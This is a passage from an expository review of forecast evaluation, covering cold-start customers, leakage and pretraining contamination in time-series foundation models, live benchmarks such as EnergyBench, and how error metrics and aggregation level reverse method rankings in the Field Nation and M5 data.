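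A simulated history is another substitute. Longarini, Rongoni and colleagues (2026), in *Time series Foundation Models based on Physics-Informed Synthetic Histories for Cold-Start Photovoltaic*, calculated what 440 solar installations would have produced in the past, given their location, equipment and the weather. They then forecast a year of real output in three ways. The errors are in kilowatt-hours per day for each kilowatt of capacity:

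| Data the model received | Length of each forecast | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated history only | 365 days | 1.019 | 1.016 |
| Simulated history and the model's own earlier forecasts | 15 days | 0.985 | 1.025 |
| Simulated history and real output so far | 15 days | 0.537 | 0.514 |

The middle row shows that forecasting 15 days at a time instead of a whole year made almost no difference by itself, so the error halved because the model received the real output. The test can't separate the benefit of learning about the installation from the benefit of having recent data. The results in all three rows are optimistic because the models received the actual weather for the days they were forecasting.

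The benefit of a complicated model is less clear once some history is available. Janssens and colleagues trained a Temporal Fusion Transformer on only 50 products or 20 electricity customers, then tested it on up to 1,000 others with zero to seven blocks of history. A block was 28 days for products and one day for electricity. Ordinary training aims for the best average accuracy on the training series. Their alternative, TMAML, simulates cold starts during training. It repeatedly adjusts the model to a short stretch of one series, checks the forecast for the next stretch, and changes the model's starting parameters so that such adjustments produce better forecasts.

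TMAML had significantly lower errors than ordinary training in 11 of 16 comparisons and higher errors in one. Compared with a baseline that repeats the range of values seen so far, it did better in only two comparisons, did worse in four and tied in ten. Three of the four worse results were for products with one to three blocks of history, from a grocery chain with a varied assortment. The first month of sales shows roughly how much a product sells, which descriptions do not, and the baseline uses this information directly. The neural network had to learn both the level and the pattern of sales because the researchers did not rescale the series. They also trained each model only once and scored a single period per series, so small differences between methods mean little.

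### Does time or novelty cost more?

Of these studies, only INTENT measures both effects, so a general answer has to rest partly on comparisons between different tests. Errors probably increase more for new entities if the model stores something about each training entity or uses predictors that identify them, since neither helps with a new one. The increase is also larger if the new entity has no history, or if the model has learned from only a few entities. Adding training entities helps only if they resemble the new ones. In BuildingsBench, increasing the number of simulated buildings from 1,000 to 900,000 made forecasts for real commercial buildings more accurate, with diminishing returns, but barely changed accuracy for homes.

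Forecasting a later period is likely to reduce accuracy more than forecasting for unseen customers if the model applies one function to everybody and has long histories, and if behaviour changes quickly. The length of the test period is a poor guide to how much accuracy falls over time, as the two-day KuaiRand test shows.

A firm with thousands of customers and a global model based on past purchases is therefore likely to have two problems. For customers with several months of purchases, the main risk is that next year will be different, and refitting the model may help. Refitting won't help with people who signed up last week, because the main problem is that they have bought almost nothing. The firm could ask them a few questions when they join, or wait a month before relying on their individual forecasts.

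## How can a model learn about the test period from other series?

A model can learn about the test period from any training series that covers that period, because a recession, a heatwave or a price rise affects many series at once. This is one form of leakage, where a model receives information that would not have been available at the forecast origin. Leakage can also come from later values of the series being forecast, or from a copy of that series stored under another name.

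### Later values of the same series

Rescaling can easily leak a series' future into the data used to forecast it. Suppose an analyst divides each customer's monthly spending by that customer's highest month over all five years of data, then tests forecasts of the fifth year. Every scaled series now peaks at 1, so if a customer's scaled spending stayed below 0.5 for the first four years, the peak must come in the fifth. A global model can learn from other customers that such low series tend to rise later, and it will forecast a rise that has no basis in the customer's actual spending history.

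Grouping customers can have the same effect. Many firms sort customers into groups such as "growing", "steady" and "lapsed", and give the model the group as an input. If the sorting uses all five years, the label "lapsed" reveals who stops buying in the test year. The analyst has to redo the sorting at each origin, as with the rescaling. Corrected figures cause a milder form of this problem, since a December total that the firm revised in February contains information from February.

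### The same data under another name

A model can learn the test values of a series from a copy that runs further than the original. Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues (2020) describe how their team used such copies in *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition*. The daily part of the competition asked for 14-day forecasts of 4,227 series, and the organisers had removed the dates. The team compared the last 14 days of each series with every earlier 14-day stretch in the collection. If two stretches had a correlation of at least 0.9999, the team rescaled the 14 days that followed the earlier stretch and submitted them as the forecast.

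After two programming errors were corrected, the method applied to 518 series, and its error on them was about 9% of that of a "no change" forecast. The team's combination of five ordinary methods beat "no change" by only 0.5% over all the daily series. The team later found 1,004 series with much longer matches, some about 4,000 days long. In 23 cases the two stretches covered the same dates, so the forecast used values from the future. Other matches may reflect faulty records, such as wrong starting dates. An R package, *tsdataleaks* (2024), now automates this kind of search. In the yearly data of the first M competition, held decades earlier, it found seven matches, three of which would have helped an entrant.

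Copies are harder to find when the model is pretrained, like Chronos or TimesFM, because its developers assembled the training data from many public archives. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 such models published up to January 2026. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only about 24 (6%) had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. One dataset on Australian electricity demand was used to train Lag-Llama and Timer, but the developers of Chronos and TimesFM used it to test their models on supposedly unfamiliar data.

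A dataset's name doesn't reliably identify its contents. The electricity readings called "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014" appear in other collections as "Electricity" and as "ECL". Another dataset, "Elecdemand", is part of the Australian data, divided by 1,000. Different data can also share a name. Two collections include car rides from 2015 under the same name and cite the same source, but one contains Uber rides and the other Lyft rides.

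A copy of a test series can also go unnoticed in the training data if it is recorded at a different frequency. Chronos was trained on solar output in all US states at five-minute and hourly intervals, and a popular benchmark, GIFT-Eval, tests models on Alabama's solar output at ten-minute, hourly, daily and weekly intervals. Meyer and colleagues argue that different frequencies are not independent, since a daily total can be calculated from the hourly values and shows the same trends and seasons. Some developers nonetheless treat them as practically independent.

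### How much a copy helps

Estimates of how much a copy improves a pretrained model's score differ widely. Aksu and colleagues, who built the GIFT-Eval benchmark, compared two versions of Moirai. The original's training data included 0.1% of the benchmark's data, and they retrained the other version on a new collection with no overlap. From these results, Meyer and colleagues calculated that the original's mean absolute percentage error was 8 percentage points lower at short horizons, 15 at medium and 29 at long. The average reduction was 4 points for the small Moirai model and 34 for the large one.

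These averages are unreliable. The two versions also differed in the rest of their training data, and the table used for the averages lists the same six pairs of errors under two datasets, which looks like a copying mistake.

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found a much smaller effect in Chronos. They compared its forecasts of daily rainfall at US gauges whose records are in its training data, which they confirmed value by value, with its forecasts at other gauges in the same network over the same years. Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on. Five models whose published training data do not list these gauges also did worse on them, so rain there was harder to forecast. After adjusting for this difference, they put the largest plausible advantage from training on a gauge's own record at about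 5 to 6% of the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the rain that fell.

They then added copies of other rainfall records to a training set and trained six models further on it. Five of them fitted an exact copy noticeably better than unseen records, but only after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model. Chronos's original training probably included each day of the gauge records about once. TimesFM also improved on a record after training only on near-copies of it or on blends of it with other records, so a renamed or resampled dataset may help it more. The small version of Moirai showed no effect after 320 exposures, which is consistent with the earlier comparison, where the larger versions gained most.

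### Other series from the same months

Comparing the two groups of rain gauges can't measure how much a model gains from related series, because both groups had neighbours in the training data that recorded the same storms. For a firm with private customer records, related series are the more serious risk, because its data are unlikely to be in a public archive but its customers all live through the same price rises and recessions.

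Holding out customers does not remove this risk. Suppose customer $i$ spends in month $t$

$$y(i,t) = a_i + c_t + \varepsilon(i,t)$$

where $a_i$ is the customer's usual level, $c_t$ is the month's effect on everybody and $\varepsilon(i,t)$ is the customer's own variation. Keeping customer $i$ out of training hides $\varepsilon(i,t)$, but the model can still estimate $c_t$ from everyone else.

Let $c_t$ be unpredictable in advance, with a standard deviation of $30, and let the customer's own variation have a standard deviation of $40. Someone who forecasts before the period and knows the customer's usual level has a root mean squared error of $\sqrt{30^2+40^2}$ = $50. A model trained on 900 other customers through the test period can work out $c_t$ almost exactly, so its error on the held-out customer is about $40. The test therefore understates the real error by a fifth. Adding training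 customers slightly increases this understatement because the model can estimate $c_t$ more precisely.

The model can use what it has learned about the test period only if its inputs identify the month being forecast. The inputs may include the date, or the months before a shock may have a recognisable shape. A test that allows this belongs in the training-period column of the grid of test cells, even though its customers are new.

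Rodrigo and Ortiz demonstrated the effect in 2024 with ridership on Madrid's public transport. They left out the metro series and trained a model on the others, which included buses and trains. The mean absolute error for the metro was 439 when the training series stopped at the start of the test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when they continued to its end. Meyer and colleagues point out that these were nearly ideal conditions for leakage, because almost every training series rose and fell with metro ridership.

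They therefore ran a test in which few of the training series were related to the target. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 484 series, of which seven were stock indices, and used it to forecast another index, the S&P 500, during 2020. In one version, the seven indices ended in December 2019. In the other, they continued through December 2020 and so included the crash at the start of the pandemic. Both versions had about 205,850 training values, so the second did not benefit from having more data. The table gives the mean absolute error over ten runs:

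| Training data | Until 1 May 2020 | Rest of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Indices end in December 2019 | 217 | 108 |
| Indices continue through 2020 | 190 | 109 |

The model with the later data did better in eight of the ten runs during the first period but had no advantage on average afterwards. This suggests that it had learned the shape of the crash rather than become a better forecaster in general. Only about 1,600 of the training values came from indices in 2020.

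The result is still weaker evidence about unrelated markets than it may appear. One of the seven indices was the Dow Jones, and most of its thirty companies are also in the S&P 500. All ten runs forecast the same crash, so they provide little evidence about other crises. Meyer and colleagues expect large pretrained models to be more susceptible because they have more capacity to memorise and more related series to learn from. But they acknowledge that the size of the effect in such models is largely unknown.

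Collections in which one series covers another's test period are easy to find. Four pretrained models draw on a collection that includes Melbourne's pedestrian counts, which have a test period in late April 2020, and Melbourne's weather up to May 2021. A firm can create a similar overlap by pooling data from several markets. Kvist and colleagues warn that a model trained on all five of their datasets would learn from Amazon purchases made after the 2020 test periods for H&M and REES46.

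### One cutoff for all the training data

As a remedy, Meyer and colleagues propose a single cutoff date. The tester finds the latest date in any compared model's training data and scores all the models only on later dates. A firm that trains its own model would apply one cutoff to all its customers and to any data it buys or pools. The rule also keeps copies of the test values out of the training data, whatever the copied series are called, because those values did not exist yet. It does not stop an analyst from using test-period values to rescale or group the customers.

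A pretrained model complicates this, because the firm did not choose its training data. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, advises organisations to rely on rolling-origin back-tests on their own data instead of public rankings. If those data are private, the model is unlikely to have trained on copies of them. But a model trained on other series up to the end of 2025 may still have an unfair advantage in a back-test on 2024.

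It is safest to start the test after the model's release. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, tried to do this with 13 forecasting methods, six of them pretrained, and a test period that began on 1 January 2026. They state that every pretrained model came out before that date, but Google announced one of them, TimesFM-3, on 31 August 2026 in Jain and Sen's *TimesFM-3* (2026). The model may still not have trained on data from 2026. Its documentation, Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, gives cutoffs of November 2023 for Wikipedia page views and the end of 2022 for Google search trends. It gives none for the rest of the training data, so neither the release date nor the documentation rules out training on data from the test period.

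A late cutoff leaves little data to test on. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had to shorten the horizon for monthly data from the usual 18 months to eight because only eight complete months had passed since the cutoff. They also had only one forecast origin for each dataset.

A firm that wants to test TimesFM-3 on monthly data would place its first origin at the end of August 2026. A six-month forecast from that origin ends in February 2027. With seven origins three months apart, as in the earlier example, the last forecast would end in August 2028. By then the firm will probably want to compare newer models, and each one moves the cutoff forward again. Older public datasets may have no usable common date, as Kvist and colleagues found with their five.

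Results after a late cutoff may also depend on whether a model has trained on similar data. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's test, the TimesFM models ranked on average 0.53 places ahead of the Chronos models on Wikipedia page views, which make up much of TimesFM's training data, and only 0.09 places ahead on everything else. A forecaster in January 2026 could properly have learned from earlier page views, so this isn't leakage. But a good score on page views is weak evidence of how well a model would forecast a firm's customers.

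### Live benchmarks

A live benchmark regularly collects forecasts before the outcomes exist, then scores them as the data arrive. *TS-Arena* (2025), from largely the same team as the audit of 401 datasets, has done this for 186 energy series in more than 5,000 rounds. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) applies a similar rule to data from several fields.

*EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) describes a live benchmark timed to the noon deadline for next-day electricity bids in much of Europe. At 11:30 each day, the benchmark takes a snapshot of the public data and runs every model on it. The models forecast the next day's electricity price, wind and solar output, and total demand for every quarter-hour in up to six market zones. A forecast that finishes after noon never counts, and nobody can change a forecast afterwards. The benchmark publishes its inputs, so outsiders can reproduce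 any forecast.

The outcomes also need care, because the first published figures for wind, solar and demand are often provisional. EnergyBench scores a day once its data are complete enough and keeps checking them for three days after delivery. It rescores the day if a correction exceeds 0.5% of the day's energy.

Running the models live also exposes them to faults that a cleaned archive may not contain. On six of the first 32 days, one of the three weather forecasts arrived with values missing. Genov and colleagues scored the affected forecasts without correcting them. A company bidding on one of those mornings could have had the same problem.

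EnergyBench's main drawback is its short record. It started on 2 October 2026, so its first results cover 32 days of one autumn, and some models joined halfway through. A live benchmark keeps models from learning the outcomes in advance, but people can still choose a favourable comparison later, and the researchers did choose which comparisons to report after seeing the results.

Live tests are also slow to use during model development, because each change has to be tested on new outcomes. *fev-bench* (2025), a collection of historical forecasting tasks, argues that live designs suit development poorly, and instead relies on developers to report which of its tasks overlap with their training data. This is faster, but it can't catch overlaps that the developers have missed. *TSFMAudit* (2026) tries to detect such overlaps by training a model briefly on a dataset and measuring how quickly its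 errors fall and how far its parameters move. Yang and colleagues tried parameter movement alone on their rain gauges, and it did not separate the records in Chronos's training data from the others.

### Series that would have been known in time

Information about the test period is legitimate if the forecaster would have had it at the forecast origin. EnergyBench has to draw this line for every input. For a price forecast made at 11:30 for the following day, it falls as follows:

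| Information | Available by 11:30? |
|---|---|
| Weather forecasts for tomorrow from that morning's or the previous night's runs | Yes |
| Grid operators' forecast of tomorrow's demand, due two hours before bidding closes | Yes |
| Today's wind and solar output | Up to about 10:30 |
| Grid operators' final forecasts of tomorrow's wind and solar output, due by 18:00 | No |
| Tomorrow's measured weather | No |

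Several published studies of electricity prices got the fourth row wrong by using the operators' wind and solar forecasts as inputs, although these forecasts came out about six hours after bidding had closed. The mistake is easy to make because an archive may label the forecasts only by the day they describe. An analyst needs to record when each value arrived as well as the date it refers to.

Excluding all information about the test period would also be a mistake. EnergyBench tested ten pretrained models with and without the permitted extra inputs, mainly weather forecasts, and found that these inputs cut the models' errors by 37 to 51%. Most of the gain came in forecasts of wind and solar output. The inputs made little difference to most models' forecasts of total demand, and recorded weather similarly did not help to forecast demand in Neupane's households.

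Sometimes a model can fairly use even measured values from the test period. Suppose Madrid's transport authority received bus counts every evening but metro counts only a month later. It could use this week's bus counts to estimate this week's metro ridership, so the test should include bus counts from the test period. If it were forecasting next month's ridership, it would have no bus counts for that month either, so the test should cut off both series at the same date.

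Users of forecasting software increasingly have to make this distinction. TimesFM-3 accepts additional series known only up to the forecast origin, such as the number of visitors to a shop, and series known in advance, such as planned promotions. Jain and Sen give the example of an ice cream seller whose forecast rises on days with planned promotions.

A back-test of that forecast should use the promotion plan as it stood at the origin, not the list of promotions that took place. If the seller adds promotions whenever sales are weak, the final list will show the model when sales were weak.

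## How do scaling, weighting and summing change the result?

Scaling, weighting and summing can each change which method looks best, even when the forecasts stay the same. A back-test produces thousands of errors for customers of very different sizes. To combine them, the analyst has to decide what to divide the errors by, how much each customer counts, and whether one customer's error may offset another's.

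### Percentage errors and WAPE

A percentage error is the error divided by the actual value. Its average over a set $S$ of forecasts is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{|S|}\sum_{S}\frac{|e(i,o,h)|}{|y(i,o+h)|}$$

For the weighted absolute percentage error, or WAPE, the analyst adds up the errors first and then divides by the sum of the actual values:

$$\text{WAPE} = 100\times\frac{\sum_{S}|e(i,o,h)|}{\sum_{S}|y(i,o+h)|}$$

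Suppose one customer spends $1,000 and the forecast is off by $50, while another spends $10 and the forecast is off by $10. The percentage errors are 5% and 100%, so the MAPE is 52.5%. The WAPE is 60/1,010, or 5.9%.

Both results are averages of 5% and 100%. The MAPE gives the two customers equal weight, while the WAPE weights them by what they spend:

$$\frac{1000}{1010}\times 5\% + \frac{10}{1010}\times 100\% = 5.9\%$$

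The large customer has 99% of the weight. A second method with errors of $100 and $2 would have a MAPE of 15% and a WAPE of 10.1%, so it would be better on one measure and worse on the other. A firm that wants to know how much money will come in should care more about the large customer, but one that makes every customer an individual offer may want them all to count equally.

*Phorecaster365* (2026), which describes a system for planning pharmaceutical sales, recommends reporting both kinds of average. It also warns that averaging the WAPEs of individual series does not give the WAPE of all the series pooled. With one month of data each, the two customers above have WAPEs of 5% and 100%, which again average 52.5%.

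The MAPE is unreliable when actual values are small. If a customer who usually spends $200 spends $1 in March, a forecast of $200 is off by 19,900%, and if the customer spends nothing, the percentage error is undefined. The measure also favours low forecasts, because a non-negative forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while the error of one that is too high has no limit. Forecasting zero for every customer therefore gives a MAPE of 100%, which can be lower than the MAPE of a carefully made forecast.

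A "symmetric" version, sMAPE, divides by the average of the actual value and the forecast, but it is lopsided in the other direction, giving low forecasts a larger error than high forecasts that miss by the same amount. If a customer spends $100, a forecast of $50 has an error of 67% and a forecast of $150 has an error of 40%. When the actual value is zero, every positive forecast has an error of 200%, however close it was.

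The WAPE has fewer of these problems because a month without spending adds nothing to the denominator. It is undefined only if all the actual values are zero, for instance when the analyst calculates it separately for a customer who has stopped buying. *Phorecaster365* recommends reporting such cases instead of replacing the missing result with an arbitrary number. If a few large accounts make up most of the spending, the pooled WAPE can be low even though the forecasts for most customers are poor.

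### Scaled errors

The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, is the scaled error that Hyndman and Koehler proposed. The simple forecast's error comes from the customer's own history, not from the test period. If there are $o$ periods of data up to the forecast origin, then

$$\text{MASE}(i,o) = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}|e(i,o,h)|}{\frac{1}{o-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{o}|y(i,t)-y(i,t-m)|}$$

The simple forecast repeats the value from $m$ periods earlier. With monthly data, $m=12$ gives the same month of the previous year and $m=1$ gives the previous month. If a customer's spending has differed by $40 on average from the same month a year earlier, forecasts that are off by $30 on average have a MASE of 0.75.

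The root mean squared scaled error, or RMSSE, uses squared errors in both places:

$$\text{RMSSE}(i,o) = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}e(i,o,h)^2}{\frac{1}{o-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{o}\left(y(i,t)-y(i,t-m)\right)^2}}$$

The denominator comes from earlier data, so a method can score below 1 without beating the simple forecast during the test, for example if the test period was unusually calm. With $m=1$, the denominator also reflects forecasts only one period ahead, so a six-month forecast may score above 1 just because forecasting further ahead is harder. Genov and colleagues avoid both problems in EnergyBench by dividing by the baseline's error over the same days as the model's forecast.

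Months without spending in the test period cause no problem for these measures, but a history of constant spending does. If a customer has paid $500 every month, the denominator is zero. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used 47 electricity series, and one nearly constant series, of Danish hydropower output, raised the average MASE of two neural networks to about a million. The models' errors on the group were otherwise unremarkable. An analyst can set a minimum for the denominator, but any minimum is somewhat arbitrary. *The Nixtlaverse* (2026), which describes a collection of forecasting software, uses none in its tests.

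MASE and RMSSE can also favour different forecasts for the same customer. Suppose a customer spends nothing in seven months of the year and $120 in each of the other five, in no predictable order. One method always forecasts zero and another always forecasts $50, the customer's average:

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 | $77 |
| $50 | $58 | $59 |

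The zero forecast has the lowest absolute error because the customer's median month is zero, although it misses all of the customer's spending. Squared error favors forecasting the average, which a firm needs if it wants the forecasts to add up to the right total. Genov and colleagues point out that most of the pretrained models in EnergyBench report a median, while their LightGBM models predict the average. The benchmark ranks by absolute error, which gives the pretrained models an advantage, so it also publishes the squared errors.

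Scaling makes a small customer count as much as a large one, and some studies use weights to give larger customers more influence again. The M5 competition weighted RMSSE by revenue across 42,840 series at twelve levels, from one product in one store to Walmart's total. *The Nixtlaverse* reports this measure beside an unweighted MASE, but for only one of its three forecast origins, because the organisers had defined the weights for a single test period. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) leaves out revenue weights because a manufacturer planning production needs an accurate forecast of the number of cars more than of revenue.

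### Averaging relative errors

Many benchmarks divide a method's error by a baseline's error, so that 0.8 means an error 20% smaller than the baseline's. A benchmark can average the daily ratios or sum the errors before dividing. Suppose the baseline is off by $100 on one day and $1 on the next, and the method by $50 and $10. The daily ratios are 0.5 and 10, and their average of 5.25 makes the method look much worse than the baseline. The ratio of the summed errors is 60/101, or 0.59, which makes it look better. Genov and colleagues sum the errors within each series before dividing, because otherwise one calm day when the baseline happened to be nearly right could dominate the result.

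They can't do the same across series, since electricity prices in euros and wind output in megawatts have no common unit. Instead, they combine the ratios for different series with a geometric mean, which multiplies the $R$ ratios together and takes the $R$th root.

Suppose a method halves the baseline's error for one customer and doubles it for another. The ratios of the method's error to the baseline's are 0.5 and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so the method appears 25% worse than the baseline. But if we divide the baseline's error by the method's instead, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and the baseline appears 25% worse than the method. The geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.5\times 2}=1$ in both cases, so the method and the baseline tie.

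The geometric mean also ranks methods in the same order whatever the baseline. If $E_{rA}$ is method A's error on task $r$ and $E_{r\beta}$ the baseline's, then

$$\frac{\left(\prod_{r} E_{rA}/E_{r\beta}\right)^{1/R}}{\left(\prod_{r} E_{rB}/E_{r\beta}\right)^{1/R}} = \left(\prod_{r}\frac{E_{rA}}{E_{rB}}\right)^{1/R}$$

and the baseline drops out. The arithmetic mean has no such property. Suppose method A is off by $10 for one customer and $40 for another, and method B by $20 and $24. Two analysts use different baselines:

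| Baseline's errors | Arithmetic mean, A | Arithmetic mean, B | Geometric mean, A | Geometric mean, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 and $80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| $80 and $30 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

With arithmetic means, the first analyst would choose A and the second would choose B. With geometric means, both would choose A.

The size of the score still depends on the baseline. The top-ranked entry in EnergyBench had a relative error of 0.130 for wind and 0.546 for total demand. The baseline repeats the values from a week earlier, which predict demand well but wind poorly, so the lower relative error for wind doesn't show that wind is easier to forecast. Each series also has equal weight, regardless of how much energy it involves, so the result measures how well a model does across a range of forecasting problems.

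A method can also score well overall while failing on one kind of task. *WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of how data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks respond when somebody changes a setting. In half the tasks the new setting had occurred before, and in the other half it lay outside anything in the history. Linear regression's error was 49% below the baseline's on the first half and about 7% above it on the second. Multiplying 0.51 by 1.067 and taking the square root gives 0.74, so its overall error was 26% below the baseline's.

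If any single error is zero, the product is zero, and the geometric mean describes the method as perfect. *fev-bench*, which has 100 tasks, prevents this by limiting each ratio to between 0.01 and 100. It then reports a skill score, the average reduction in error compared with the baseline:

$$\text{skill}_j = 1-\exp\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\log\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{E_{rj}}{E_{r\beta}};\,0.01,\,100\right)\right)$$

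The upper limit keeps one disastrous forecast from dominating the result. But once a ratio reaches either limit, the ranking no longer depends only on the methods. Ashok and colleagues use the same formula.

In *This Time is Different*, Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues (2025) use another fix when scoring forecasts from Toto, a pretrained model from the software company Datadog. Their benchmark contains computer-system measurements that can stay constant for long stretches, so models sometimes forecast them with no error. They add 0.00001 to each score before taking logarithms. They also group series where the baseline has zero error separately, and report the plain mean absolute error for that group.

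These repairs only partly remove the influence of a zero error. If a method matches the baseline on 99 tasks and has no error on one, its overall error is 4.5% below the baseline's with the limits in *fev-bench*, and 11% below it with the addition that Cohen and colleagues use. The effect is tiny in their benchmark because it has 7,416 test cases. A firm with a few dozen customers should check whether one perfect forecast explains its result.

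### Win rates

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a method has the smaller error. With $M$ methods and $R$ tasks, *fev-bench* calculates it as

$$W_j = \frac{1}{R(M-1)}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{k\neq j}\left(\mathbb{1}[E_{rj}<E_{rk}]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[E_{rj}=E_{rk}]\right)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A tie counts as half a win.

Win rates ignore how large the differences are. A method that is 1% better than its rival for nine customers and ten times worse for the tenth has a 90% win rate. For the same reason, a single bad series can't distort win rates much. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the methods on each series and averaged the ranks, and they reached the same conclusion about the electricity group with or without the Danish hydropower series.

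Win rates also depend on which other methods are included. Suppose A beats B for six of ten customers, so A's win rate is 60% and B's is 40%. The analyst then adds method C, which does worse than both for those six customers and falls between them for the other four. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B now wins 70% and ranks first, although neither method's forecasts have changed. *fev-bench* therefore also reports the skill score, which doesn't change when other methods are added.

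EnergyBench compares models on each day of each series and turns the results into chess-style ratings. Beating a strong model raises a rating more than beating a weak one, but the margin doesn't matter. One LightGBM model beat the grid operators' own forecasts in only 44% of the wind and solar comparisons that included both, though their overall errors were about equal, so its wins must have been by wider margins than its losses. A simple linear model that used weather forecasts had a lower average relative error than the pretrained model Timestral without them (0.451 against 0.511), but also a lower rating (946 against 995). The two were not tested on exactly the same days, which may explain part of that difference.

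A benchmark also needs a rule for missing forecasts. When a model crashes on a task, *fev-bench* assigns it the baseline's error for that task. Genov and colleagues exclude failed runs from the comparison, which they consider fair only because they run every model themselves. If companies submitted their own forecasts, they could skip difficult days.

### One marketplace, two rankings

Scoring individual customers instead of their total can change the result more than any of these choices. Islam and Mohammed (2026) show this in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, using data from their employer, Field Nation, a marketplace where businesses hire technicians for on-site work. The data give the monthly value of completed work for 5,779 business customers over the 67 months from January 2021 to July 2026.

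The researchers compared 24 forecasting methods and one reference forecast. The method Field Nation used takes the value from the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent growth. The others included traditional statistical methods, methods for irregular demand, global models trained on all customers together, and six pretrained models. All forecasts covered the next six months, and the researchers retrained the global models at every forecast origin.

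| | Market total | Individual customers |
|---|---|---|
| Series scored | 1 | 1,887 |
| Forecast origins | 22 | 8 |
| Methods compared | 19 | 25 |
| Measure used for the ranking | WAPE | RMSSE |
| Rank of the company's method | 2nd | 23rd |
| Methods significantly better than it | 0 | 19 |
| Methods significantly worse than it | 10 | 4 |

Someone who looked only at the first column would probably keep the company's method. Someone who looked only at the second would replace it.

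The columns differ in more than the unit of analysis, so Islam and Mohammed repeated the comparison using the same 19 methods and eight origins for both. The company's method again ranked second on the total, and it ranked 17th for individual customers. When they used RMSSE instead of WAPE, it ranked first on the total.

A total also gives large customers more influence, which could have caused the reversal. To check, the researchers weighted each customer's score by average monthly spending. The company's method rose only from 23rd to 20th of 25. Adding up absolute errors in dollars, as the WAPE does, gave a similar result. With a longer horizon of twelve months, no method moved more than three places in the customer ranking.

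The significance results partly reflect how many errors each test used. The test on the total used 126 monthly errors, while the test on customers used 66,068 and could therefore detect much smaller differences. Many of the customer errors come from the same months and are not independent. When the researchers averaged the differences over customers within each month and tested the 25 monthly averages, all 19 methods were still significantly better than the company's. They also redrew the set of customers at random 2,000 times, and the company's method ranked 23rd in 1,992 of those draws.

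It is less clear which method was best. DeepAR and N-HiTS, two neural networks trained on all the customers, had the lowest average RMSSE, at 0.806 and 0.809. TimesFM followed at 0.831, and the company's method had 1.090. But the two networks need more history than some customers had, so their averages leave out about a tenth of the cases. In the cases that every method could forecast, IMAPA, a method for irregular demand, had the best average rank, followed by TimesFM and DeepAR, but the differences were too small to show which of the three was best. The best method also varied with buying habits. N-HiTS did best for customers who bought regularly in similar amounts, IMAPA for those who bought occasionally in similar amounts, and DeepAR for those whose amounts varied widely.

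LightGBM and a seasonal trend model both had a lower average RMSSE than the company's method, but they were significantly worse when tested on absolute errors. RMSSE uses squared and scaled errors instead.

### Why the ranking reverses

The error of the total and the WAPE both give large customers more weight. Positive and negative errors can cancel in the error of the total, $|\sum_i e_i|$, but not in the WAPE, which uses $\sum_i |e_i|$.

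Cancellation can help one method more than another. Take 1,000 customers whose spending varies for two reasons. A seasonal pattern raises or lowers everybody's spending by the same amount, with a standard deviation of $10. Each customer's own purchases also vary, independently of everyone else's, with a standard deviation of $40. One method repeats last year's value for the same month, and the other forecasts each customer's long-run average. Their root mean squared errors are:

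| | One customer | Total of 1,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's value | $57 | $1,789 |
| Long-run average | $41 | $10,080 |

Last year's value reflects the season, but also any unusual purchases the customer made that month. For a single customer, copying those purchases reduces accuracy more than including the season improves it. When customers are summed, the unusual purchases largely cancel while the seasonal effects add up, so forecasting with last year's value is much more accurate than the other method.

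In the Field Nation data, the market total typically moved by 7% of its average level in a month, while the median customer moved by 32%. If customers were equally large and independent, summing 21 of them would reduce 32% to 7%, and summing 1,887 would reduce it to less than 1%. So much of the movement does not cancel, probably because customers share seasonal patterns and a few accounts are very large.

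Islam and Mohammed also looked at what happens between the two extremes. They sorted all 5,779 customers by size, divided them into groups and forecast each group's total with the same 19 methods. The last column shows how many of the group totals had regular, fairly even sales:

| Groups | Customers per group | Company method's rank by RMSSE | Its place by average rank | Regular, even sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
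| 1 | 5,779 | 5th | 5th | 100% |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14th | 12th | 57% |
| 25 | 231 | 14th | 14th | 51% |
| 125 | 46 | 17th | 16th | 50% |
| 625 | 9 | 17th | 17th | 27% |

Most of the fall happens at the first split, when each group still has more than a thousand customers. This is partly because sorting by size puts the large customers into one group. With random groups, the method's rank by WAPE fell more gradually, from 2nd to 6th, then 10th, 15th and 16th.

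The first row conflicts with the earlier check, in which the company's method ranked first on the total by RMSSE. The table uses 23 origins for the total, so the conflict may come from a different selection of dates. A single series provides few results, and several methods were close. The method's exact rank on the total is therefore uncertain, but in every version it ranked far higher there than among individual customers.

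### The same test on shop sales and tourism

To see whether the reversal was peculiar to Field Nation, Islam and Mohammed ran a smaller version of the test on the Walmart data from the M5 competition. They added up the daily sales by month and compared seven simple methods, one of which worked like Field Nation's. M5 has natural levels, so nobody had to construct groups:

| Level | Series | Rank of the last-year method, out of 7 |
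|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 1st |
| States | 3 | 1st |
| Stores | 10 | 1st |
| Categories within a store | 30 | 4th |
| Departments within a store | 70 | 4th |
| Products within a store | 30,490 | 7th |

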